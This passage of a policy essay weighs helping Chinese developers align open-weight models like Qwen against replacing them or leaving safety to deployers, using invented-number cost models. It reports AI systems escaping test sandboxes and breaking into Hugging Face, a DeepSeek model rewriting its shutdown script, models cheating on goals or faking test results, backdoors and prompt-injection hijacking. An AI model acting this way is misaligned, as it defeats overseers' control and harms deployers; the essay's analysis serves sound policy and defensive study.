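### A worked example with invented numbers

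Multiplying the premises together gives a rough estimate of the yearly benefit to Western deployers:

$$B = N \times h \times s \times f \times a$$

$N$ is the number of Western deployments of the model, and $h$ is the harm a given defect causes per deployment per year. $s$ is the share of a property of the original model that survives modification, so at 0.5, half of an improvement made by the original developer reaches the deployed product. $f$ is the share of the harm that the fix removes where it survives, and $a$ is the chance that the developer adopts the help.

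In this example, which uses invented numbers, 10,000 deployments each lose $5,000 a year to the defect, for a total of $50 million. If half of the source property survives, the fix can affect $25 million of that loss, and it removes 40% of the $25 million, or $10 million. With a one-in-ten chance that the developer adopts the help, the expected benefit is $1 million a year. If only a tenth of the property survives, the expected benefit falls to $200,000 a year.

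A programme that costs $0.5 million a year would pay for itself in the first case and lose money in the second. It breaks even when a quarter of the property survives. Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to make it lose money, however heavily Western firms use the models.

Funding for the programme would probably have to come from a government or a charity. In the example, a benefit of $1 million across 10,000 deployments is $100 each, so no single deployer has a reason to pay for it. The American labs that know most about alignment would be strengthening a competitor if they funded it.

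Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. The chance of adoption should cover only repairs that the developer would not have made anyway. If Alibaba is about to fix hijacking because customers are complaining, help with hijacking is worth little. And $N$ should include only deployments that will move to the repaired version.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose 9,900 of the deployments are small classifiers that lose nothing and the other 100 are coding agents that lose $500,000 a year each. The total is still $50 million, but only the survival share for those 100 agents matters, and helping the 100 firms directly might be cheaper than persuading Alibaba to act. The real distribution may well look something like this, since small models dominate downloads and a few large ones do much of the demanding work.

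### Loss of control does not depend on who the customers are

The formula leaves out the harm that worries many safety researchers most. If an AI system in China escapes human control and copies itself across the internet, or attacks infrastructure, it threatens everyone, whether or not Western companies such as Airbnb run Qwen. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* bases its case on this danger and never mentions Western customers.

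Anyone who takes loss of control seriously already has a selfish reason to help, and Western use of the models adds only modestly to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the West $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. With the same 40% reduction and one-in-ten chance of adoption, help is worth $4 million a year, four times the benefit to deployers in the better case above. That figure doesn't depend on the number of Western deployments.

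Recent incidents support this objection. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not a customer that had deployed the model with too much access. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists other models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations, including Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These incidents began during testing, so a model could harm a country where it has no commercial users.

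The reply is that a misbehaving model can reach more once a company has deployed it. A model that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou has to break into an American company, whereas one that the company has installed as a coding agent already has a login, access to the source code and permission to run programs. Its actions also look like normal work, so they are less likely to raise an alarm. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, who attributes much of the danger to the software around a model, which can give it access to files or let it run code. A thousand firms that build agents on the same base model may also share the same flaw, and could then all fail in the same way at about the same time.

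This is a good reply, but it applies to only a small minority of the Chinese models that people download. It applies much better to Composer 2, the Kimi derivative inside Cursor, than to a Qwen model that summarises support calls.

The firm that deploys a model can also reduce the risk, because it, rather than Moonshot, sets the permissions that make an installed model dangerous. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall also interviewed, says safety increasingly depends on the permissions an agent receives and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A firm can tighten both without waiting for the next version of Kimi.

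Finally, Western users do not all want the same changes to Chinese models. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first turned to commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. If Western help had made that model refuse as often as the American ones, Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, would have been worse off. Teaching a model to follow its user's intentions and ignore instructions planted by an attacker would not have this drawback, so Western self-interest is a better reason to help with alignment than to export American-style refusals.

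## The case for replacing Chinese models instead

A better-aligned Qwen would still be Alibaba's model. People who think the danger lies in relying on a Chinese supplier don't think better alignment solves much. Their reasoning implies that it could do harm, because a safer model wins more customers. Two documents from 2026 make the fullest case for replacing Chinese models. One is the joint report of 20 November by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The other is Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler previously led AI policy in a technology office at the State Department.

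Both documents accept the first two premises of the case for helping, that American firms use these models and that the models' flaws come with them. Remler addresses the objection that firms can avoid the risks by running the models on their own servers. Doing so keeps the data out of China, but a copy of DeepSeek on an American server still has its political slant and is still vulnerable to agent hijacking. The documents' disagreement with those who want to help is about the remedy.

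### Harder to find than a Huawei radio, easier to replace

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers, threatened American networks. Carriers, mainly small rural ones, kept installing it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power-grid operators already relied on them by the time Washington restricted new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025. The chairmen want the government to act on Chinese AI before Americans rely on it in the same way.

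They think AI will be worse in one respect, because models are harder to find than radios. A radio sits at a known address, has a serial number and appears on an invoice. A firm that downloads an open-weight model pays nobody. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file no longer matches the original. The firm can then rename the model and sell access to a second firm, which builds it into a product for a third. In the known cases, outsiders found out by luck. An independent developer identified the Kimi model under Cursor's Composer 2. Remler describes users of Cursor and another coding tool, Windsurf, who noticed Chinese characters in the output and then tricked the models into stating that they were built on Zhipu's GLM. Those statements are weak evidence, since models are often wrong about their own identity.

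The comparison is poor in other respects. Carriers that bought Huawei's radios needed spare parts and software updates, but a downloaded model needs nothing more from Alibaba. Replacing a model also doesn't require crews to climb towers, and DoorDash's longest estimate for doing it was six months.

Remler thinks this understates the problem for large organisations. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but a large company or a ministry has built its workflows and tests around one model, its purchasing rules favour the incumbent, and a fine-tuned model may hold know-how that is hard to reproduce in a new one. This is plausible, but Remler's clearest examples are state bodies and energy companies in developing countries and the Gulf. DoorDash, a large American company, gave investigators a mostly reassuring answer, though it had strong reason to reassure them.

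Remler also describes two kinds of dependence that can arise without lock-in. Code that a model writes for a start-up may end up with a defence contractor, so a company can't keep Chinese models out of sensitive work just by reserving them for trivial tasks. And if Qwen becomes the standard model for phones and laptops, chipmakers will want their chips to run it well, and Alibaba can choose which of them gets advance information. This second worry fits the download figures, since Qwen dominates small models, and aligning Qwen wouldn't remove it.

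According to Prokerala, the committees also found a July 2026 tender for a Chinese army cyber-training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. American companies use some of the same model families. Because Qwen's weights are public, Alibaba cannot make them harder to hijack for Airbnb without also doing so for the People's Liberation Army.

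### What the chairmen and Remler recommend

The House report contains 12 recommendations and *Red Lines* contains six. They overlap on testing, threat information and allies, but only the chairmen propose a substitute for Chinese models or limits on who may use them.

| Aim | House Homeland Security Committee | Remler |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a substitute | A national initiative for American open-weight models | No proposal |
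| Trace what firms run | A standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" | No proposal |
| Test and warn | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | Public risk assessments within 72 hours of a release, security alerts, classified testing at national laboratories, testing guidelines for cloud companies |
| Restrict use | No Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work or high-risk functions of critical infrastructure | No proposal |
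| Share threat information | Shared threat information and stronger defences | A centre where American developers can pool what they know about Chinese AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| Respond to distillation | Costs for companies that extract capabilities illicitly | No proposal |
| Work with allies | Lasting common rules | Monthly meetings with a core group |

An AI bill of materials would work like an ingredients list. Anysphere would record that Composer 2 started from a particular version of Kimi, and a company that built on Composer 2 would pass the entry on. The list would be reliable only if every firm in the chain were honest, and someone would have to decide when a model stops counting as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". A rule against Chinese-developed models would presumably still cover that version, even though the company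 has already paid to change how it behaves.

The proposed limits would leave most commercial use alone, so Airbnb could still use Qwen to summarise support calls. A firm that sells to the federal government would have to keep Chinese models out of that work, though Bot Mutiny notes a narrow process for waivers.

Remler's list is milder than the analysis before it. Remler writes that the threat justifies tougher tools, including investment restrictions and a Commerce Department programme that can block foreign technology on security grounds. But Remler argues that Washington cannot target them well until it knows more. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late. Remler wants Congress to give the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), $10 million to $20 million a year to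 assess the models quickly.

Rapid public testing might also improve Chinese models, though that is not its purpose. Remler reports that several Chinese developers' newer models largely stopped refusing harmful biology questions, and that the refusals returned only after public benchmarks revealed the drop. If Chinese companies fix what outsiders measure, publishing an assessment shows them what to fix. Remler could accept this, since the same assessment warns American buyers.

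### Distillation, and why help looks like a reward

Many Americans object to helping Chinese developers because they believe those developers have been stealing from American ones. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made this accusation officially on 8 September 2026 in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that since at least late 2024 these companies have drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

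Worked reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows the new model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to how the companies got the answers. American developers don't sell access in China, and they forbid customers from training rival models on their outputs. According to the agencies, the companies got around these restrictions through resellers that hide who the user is, a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

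Some of the details don't make sense. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Most of the other models on it came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't clear the companies, but they are a reason to be careful with the specifics.

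Nathan Lambert, whose download counts show how far Chinese open models have spread, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks." According to bayesiansapien's summary of *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he argues that it conflates a standard training method that every laboratory uses with abusive extraction, in which a company fakes its identity, breaks the terms of use or tricks a model into revealing its reasoning. He worries that this confusion is driving bills and committee investigations aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

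The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Even if that is true, the timing limits how much of K3's ability it can explain. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Anthropic also switched Fable off worldwide for part of June, after the US government ordered it to exclude foreigners. The Information puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open model in the world. Developers normally spend months on the main training of a model that size, so answers from Fable could have shaped only the last stage, though that stage matters a lot for coding and reasoning. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just beaten Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard.

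The chairmen also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from selling training data to Chinese laboratories, though they treat the figure as unconfirmed.

Even with these doubts, help can look like a reward. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House select committee for the America First Policy Institute, argued that China is short of capital, talent and chips and so must compete by illegitimate means. An American who accepts this will see a programme to improve Qwen as a reward for a company that has already extracted capabilities from American models. The programme might also encourage more extraction, because Americans would have responded to it with help. The Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting controlled items to listed companies without a licence, so hands-on technical help could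 need official permission that published research does not.

Remler also objects that Beijing means something else by "safety". Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", and an official framework lists challenges to the social order among its safety risks. Remler calls people who advocate cooperation "willfully ignorant" of this. China's disclosure rules are a more practical problem. Since 2021 they have required companies to report security flaws to the government before making them public. If those rules cover weaknesses in AI models, an American who privately helps Alibaba find a flaw in Qwen may also be telling Chinese intelligence about a flaw in Airbnb's software.

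That is a strong reason to publish findings instead of handing them to Alibaba privately, or at least to warn American deployers at the same time. The complaint about theft is a weaker reason to leave the models unsafe, since a coding agent that fakes its test results harms the customer who runs it more than the company that trained it. As a countermeasure, the agencies advise American laboratories to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copying less useful. If this works, Chinese models will learn from worse data, and American firms will download those models.

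### Would safer models win more customers?

The market objection has four steps:

1. Some Western organisations avoid Chinese models, or limit their use, because they doubt the models are safe.
2. Better alignment, especially if public tests confirm it, removes some of that doubt.
3. More organisations then adopt the models, and the newcomers are disproportionately the large, cautious ones that find it hardest to leave.
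4. Their reliance gives the developers, and through them Beijing, more influence.

Beijing wants this kind of influence. The chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A remark by Remler supports the second step. Remler finds it odd that Chinese developers publish so little about security testing, since makers of open models would normally document it "to encourage uptake".

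The objection can be set against the gains from help. Let $h$ be the yearly harm that a defect does to each deployment, $r$ the share of that harm the help removes, $d$ the yearly cost to the West of each deployment's dependence, and $g$ the growth in Western use that the improvement causes. Help does more harm than good when

$$(1+g)\,\bigl[h(1-r)+d\bigr] > h+d.$$

In the previous section's invented example, each deployment caused $5,000 of harm, and a successful fix removed 20% of it. If dependence on Chinese models costs nothing, Western use would have to grow by 25% to cancel the gain. If dependence costs $5,000 per deployment, growth of about 11% is enough, and at $20,000 about 4%. This calculation slightly understates the case for helping, because it leaves out the harm new users would have suffered from the models they would otherwise have run. Two camps can therefore agree about Qwen's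 defects and still disagree about repairing them, because someone who thinks dependence is a grave national danger would oppose a fix that they expected to increase use by even a few percent.

Making Chinese models safer probably wouldn't attract many extra customers. The chairmen found that companies adopt these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and they accept that companies have these reasons in their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies to ignore security to save money. If he is right, a safer Qwen would gain few customers, because the firms that want a cheap model already have one. People who want to replace the models can't easily argue both that buyers ignore safety and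 that a safer model would win them over.

They could reply that the two claims describe different buyers. Fortune found companies experimenting with Chinese models more than switching to them completely, so many buyers could still be won over. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Thomson Reuters wanted Qwen enough to retrain it for safety, accuracy and neutrality. A safer original would have saved it some of that work, and a company with a smaller budget might adopt Qwen only if the work were already done.

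However, much of the caution is about who made the model. A bank that avoids Qwen because regulators or customers might object to Alibaba will still avoid a better-behaved Qwen. The proposed bans likewise apply to Chinese-developed models however well they score on safety tests. Better behavior therefore probably has little market effect for now. The effect would grow if Washington adopted Remler's guidelines for cloud companies, which would make hosts publish safety tests before offering a Chinese model. Remler found that only Microsoft claimed to have tested one rigorously. If test results decided which models large customers see in a cloud company's catalogue, developers would have something to gain by passing.

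Fixes that buyers never notice would avoid the problem. A method that makes a model less likely to evade oversight during long tasks wouldn't appear in a sales comparison, so it would hardly change $g$. Resistance to hijacking is much more visible to buyers, and it is also one of the properties Western deployers most need.

### American models that could take their place

Replacing Chinese models requires viable alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the problem as a choice between American models that are expensive or proprietary and Chinese ones that are cheap and capable. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

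By late 2026 the American options included Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Price need not prevent a switch to these models. Anyone can download an open model without paying for each use, so the main cost is computing power, and two models of similar size and design cost about the same to run whoever trained them. The large price gap is between Chinese open models and the best closed American ones. Even there, list prices can mislead, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens to finish the job. Remler notes that the most popular Chinese models on OpenRouter were up to 17 times cheaper than American rivals, but that CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek-R1 to reach a similar level of performance.

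Quality and range are harder to match. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone had 32 models, from half a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-oss has 20 billion and needs a powerful graphics card. A firm that wants a tiny model to sort support tickets has had more Chinese models to choose from. Among larger models, K3 is far bigger than models such as Muse-Glimmer-30B. American developers seem best placed to compete on mid-sized models, where Nemotron and Muse Glimmer already have users.

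The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that, to close the gap, the chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power and to have agencies use the resulting models. They expect government use to build confidence among private buyers. They made the appeal hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

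I think American firms could replace Chinese models for most of the uses they have described within a year or two, if there were a competitive American model in each size class. Producing those models is the difficult part. Companies change models often anyway, so they can easily move to an American one if it is the best available when they next choose. If it isn't, they will choose another Chinese one, and getting them to switch will depend on disclosure rules or appeals to patriotism. Replacement also solves only the problem of dependence, since an American model that follows instructions hidden in an email harms its deployer just as a Chinese one does.

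### Washington, Beijing and how long the use will last

As of December 2026, American companies can still legally use Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration has so far favored embarrassing companies that use them over banning the models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers found guilty of theft through distillation, but none had been sanctioned for it by late November. The government has also been inconsistent in its criticism, as Reuters reported in September that a federal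 website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

American chip policy could reduce the supply of new Chinese models without restricting their users. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used such data centres outside China to train on Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Slower releases would make Chinese models less attractive to buyers who always want the newest model, and would give American developers time to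 catch up.

Beijing may also restrict overseas access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, describes meetings in June and early July at which the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future releases. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models.

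The draft rules of 16 October were less strict. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, among 40 additions to its export catalogue. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a website, app or programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said open-source releases would get automatic licences. The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies can carry on selling "as usual". The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November.

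These rules would affect Western firms that are careful with their data. Airbnb downloads weights so that its guests' messages stay off Chinese servers, and Beijing wants to supervise the export of weights. A firm that sends its prompts to DeepSeek's servers in China would be unaffected. Automatic licensing may turn out to be a formality, but once companies have to register, the ministry can become stricter whenever it likes. If it did so only for the largest models, the West would keep access to the small Qwens that people download most but lose access to the models powerful enough for alignment to matter greatly.

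Help pays off only through future releases that Western firms adopt, so a shrinking market weakens the case for it. Suppose, using the previous section's invented numbers, that a fix would be worth $1 million a year at today's level of use and the programme costs $0.5 million a year. If Western use halves every year and the first fix takes a year to reach deployers, the fix will be worth only $0.5 million a year when it arrives. That just covers the programme's cost for that year, and the programme loses money from then on. Publishing research costs much less than hands-on assistance, so it can be worthwhile even if Western firms stop using Chinese models sooner.

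None of these measures removes the copies that Western firms already have. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the licence, the US sanctions the developer or China stops the next release. It also keeps any defects it had when it was downloaded, and if new Chinese versions stop coming, only the people running the model will be left to deal with those defects.

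## The case for leaving safety to those who deploy the models

If no new version of Qwen is released, Airbnb will have to deal with the flaws in the one it has. Some writers think firms like Airbnb should do most of that work even if one is. Whoever runs an open-weight model can test and retrain it, and decides what input it gets, which tools it can use and whether a person checks its output. If these controls are enough, Western firms can use Chinese models safely without Beijing's cooperation, and Washington has no need to ban them.

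If this view is right, Alibaba may be no better than Qwen's users at fixing the model's defects, and helping is worth less. In the earlier invented example, help was worth $1 million a year to Western deployers and cost $0.5 million. If deployers halve the harm themselves, help is worth $0.5 million and only breaks even.

### Who controls what

A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the model the tools and access to run it. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, concludes in *Responsibility follows control* that whoever connected those tools and granted that access should answer for the result. He would make model developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and firms that build products responsible for permissions and deployment. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall interviewed,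 applies the same idea to audits, which he thinks should look at the "whole system around a model".

The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control and that can each be more or less open. Airbnb's assistant has weights from Alibaba but runs on American servers with permissions that Airbnb set, so calling it a Chinese model describes only one component. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, published by Lawfare, Sharma (2026) calls for scrutinising each component and inspecting both open and closed models.

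Some Chinese commentators agree. In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised companies to prefer Western models for cybersecurity. A Chinese AI expert replied in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) that deployment, data isolation, access permissions and security management matter more than where a developer is based. Neither side is neutral, since OpenAI sells competing models and Global Times is a state newspaper.

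In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, says that what matters is who "owns and operates" the server. That determines where a firm's data goes, but the model behaves the same on any server.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) gives a better reason to give less weight to a model's nationality. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal, though this doesn't show that all models cheat equally often. If Chinese models are easier to hijack on average, a buyer without test results can reasonably use origin as a rough guide, but testing the particular model is better.

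### Testing every capable model instead of banning Chinese ones

A ban on Chinese models would be hard to define. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would apply to an American company running the weights on its own servers, or to a start-up's improved version that someone later hosts in Europe. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Chatham House advises Britain not to copy such a ban, because it would most hurt firms that can't afford the largest American labs' models. It cites an estimate from the venture capital firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

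Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring all capable models, American and Chinese, to pass safety tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. China might refuse to take part, but it already makes foreign developers submit their models for review before offering them to the Chinese public. The US government has already run a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

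Withdrawing a model would do little about copies firms already have. The proposed tests also focus on dangers to the public, so a model could pass all of them and still obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. The proposal therefore leaves deployers to deal with most of the harms they face themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Chatham House, the models reportedly got out through an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached an internet-connected machine and stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made a processing server run its code. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters.

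Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged actions. They tried leading American models through their makers' online services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. The work took hours instead of the days they say it usually takes, and they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside their systems.

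Deployers don't always want stricter refusals, and open weights let each firm choose how strict to be. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could have taken that choice away.

The incident is weaker evidence for Chinese models in particular, because the comparison was between filtered online services and an unfiltered download. An American open-weight model might have worked too. Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other firms to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

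### Testing and retraining

A firm that wants a Qwen derivative to answer customer emails can test it by hiding instructions in a few hundred sample emails and counting how often the model obeys them. EU agencies are already evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, as Ofonagoro reported in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

Testing finds common failures but can miss rare ones. If a model resists all $n$ attacks, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by

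$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 test attacks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. If one in a thousand contained an attack, a figure invented for illustration, a 1% failure rate would mean nearly one successful hijacking a day. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, and real attackers invent new ones.

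Testing is worst at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives firms a way to look for hidden behaviours without knowing the trigger. The method examines the model's internal activity, so it needs the weights. It found signs of something like censorship in several released models, including Chinese ones. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that current scanners catch only some backdoors and that ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable for finding them. Researchers have planted backdoors in Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

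If a test finds a fault, the firm can retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. Retraining suits frequent faults that the firm can describe, but it can't target faults that nobody has noticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The firm therefore has to test the model again after retraining.

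Repeating the developer's whole alignment process is often too slow and expensive for a deployer. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a cheaper patch for fine-tuned models that requires no further training. The patch uses the original aligned model as its reference, so it probably can't add much safety that the original lacked. The paper tested the patch on fixed prompts, but not against attacks that adapt to the patched model.

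### Filters, permissions and isolation

A filter on a model's inputs and outputs can stop a customer from using a firm's chatbot to plan a crime, and it can catch some hijacking attempts and leaks of personal data. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can switch a filter off, but a firm that wants to protect itself has no reason to do so.

Filters also seem to reduce some misbehaviour by the model itself. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure is the relevant one for a firm that downloads the weights and adds no guardrails. A filter will probably miss subtly insecure code or an invented test result, because neither looks suspicious. A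 filter that is too strict recreates the problem Hugging Face had.

Least-privilege permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. This limits the damage from a hijacking, a backdoor or a mistake. Suppose a support assistant can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. An attacker who tricks it a thousand times in one day gets $50,000, but a daily limit of $2,000 on all refunds reduces the loss to $2,000. The firm can set that limit without knowing how Alibaba trained the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise describes hidden compromises as hard to rule out but "straightforward to constrain at carefully designed system boundaries".

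Permissions can't prevent harm from actions the agent's job requires. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so it can also make bad changes. Human review helps, but if a person has to check everything the agent does, the firm loses most of the savings from using it.

A sandbox protects a firm's important systems if an agent runs destructive code, and it can stop stolen data from leaving. Isolation works less well for an agent that needs email or the internet to do its job. Models can also escape, as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did from an environment built by one of the world's most capable AI companies. According to Just Security, Anthropic's models also escaped and attacked three organisations, and neither company noticed until days or weeks later. Few deployers would do better against a model that strong. Firms can at least keep activity logs where the agent can't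 alter them.

### Knowing which model is inside

A firm can also record which model and version each product contains. These records don't prevent harm by themselves, but if researchers find a flaw in one version of Qwen, the firm will know which products to fix, when it might otherwise not know that it has a problem.

The US government has already run into this difficulty. In October 2026 federal civilian agencies had to remove DeepSeek from their systems, along with other companies' products built on it, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). To find those products, agencies have to rely on what their suppliers know and are willing to tell them. The House chairmen's proposed ingredients list for AI products would make this easier, even for a firm that has no objection to Chinese models.

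### Small firms and repeated work

Airbnb has engineers who can do all this, but a dentist's office with an appointment chatbot doesn't, and the chatbot's supplier may not have done it either. Remler notes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that, according to Microsoft's documentation, models it doesn't sell directly, which include open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Microsoft leaves safety evaluation to the customer. A small firm could easily assume that a model in Microsoft's catalogue had passed some kind of check.

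Thousands of firms would also repeat the same work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 firms use one model, and that each spends $40,000 on general safety tests and $10,000 on setting permissions for its own product. Together they spend $500 million. If one organisation did the general tests and published them, the total would be about $100 million. In practice, many small firms would skip the tests and release untested products.

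Each firm has to repeat the $10,000 part whatever Alibaba does, because Alibaba can't know whether that firm's assistant should issue refunds. A public body could take over most of the general testing. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong US testing centre that regularly evaluates Chinese models. Money isn't the only obstacle, though. CAISI, the existing centre, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department kept the results internal for months.

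Public tests find flaws but don't fix them. The original developer has an advantage here, since Alibaba can fix the next Qwen once for everyone. But the licences on most Qwen models allow an American firm or a university to publish a repaired version. Someone would have to pay for the repairs and repeat them for each new release, and users of the repaired version would always be a little behind, but this might still be easier than persuading Alibaba to fix the flaws itself.

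Liability could push firms to take the safety measures that only they can take. Buytaert compares AI to driving, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later causes a crash. A company that had to pay when its hijacked assistant leaked customers' data would have a reason to restrict what the assistant can access.

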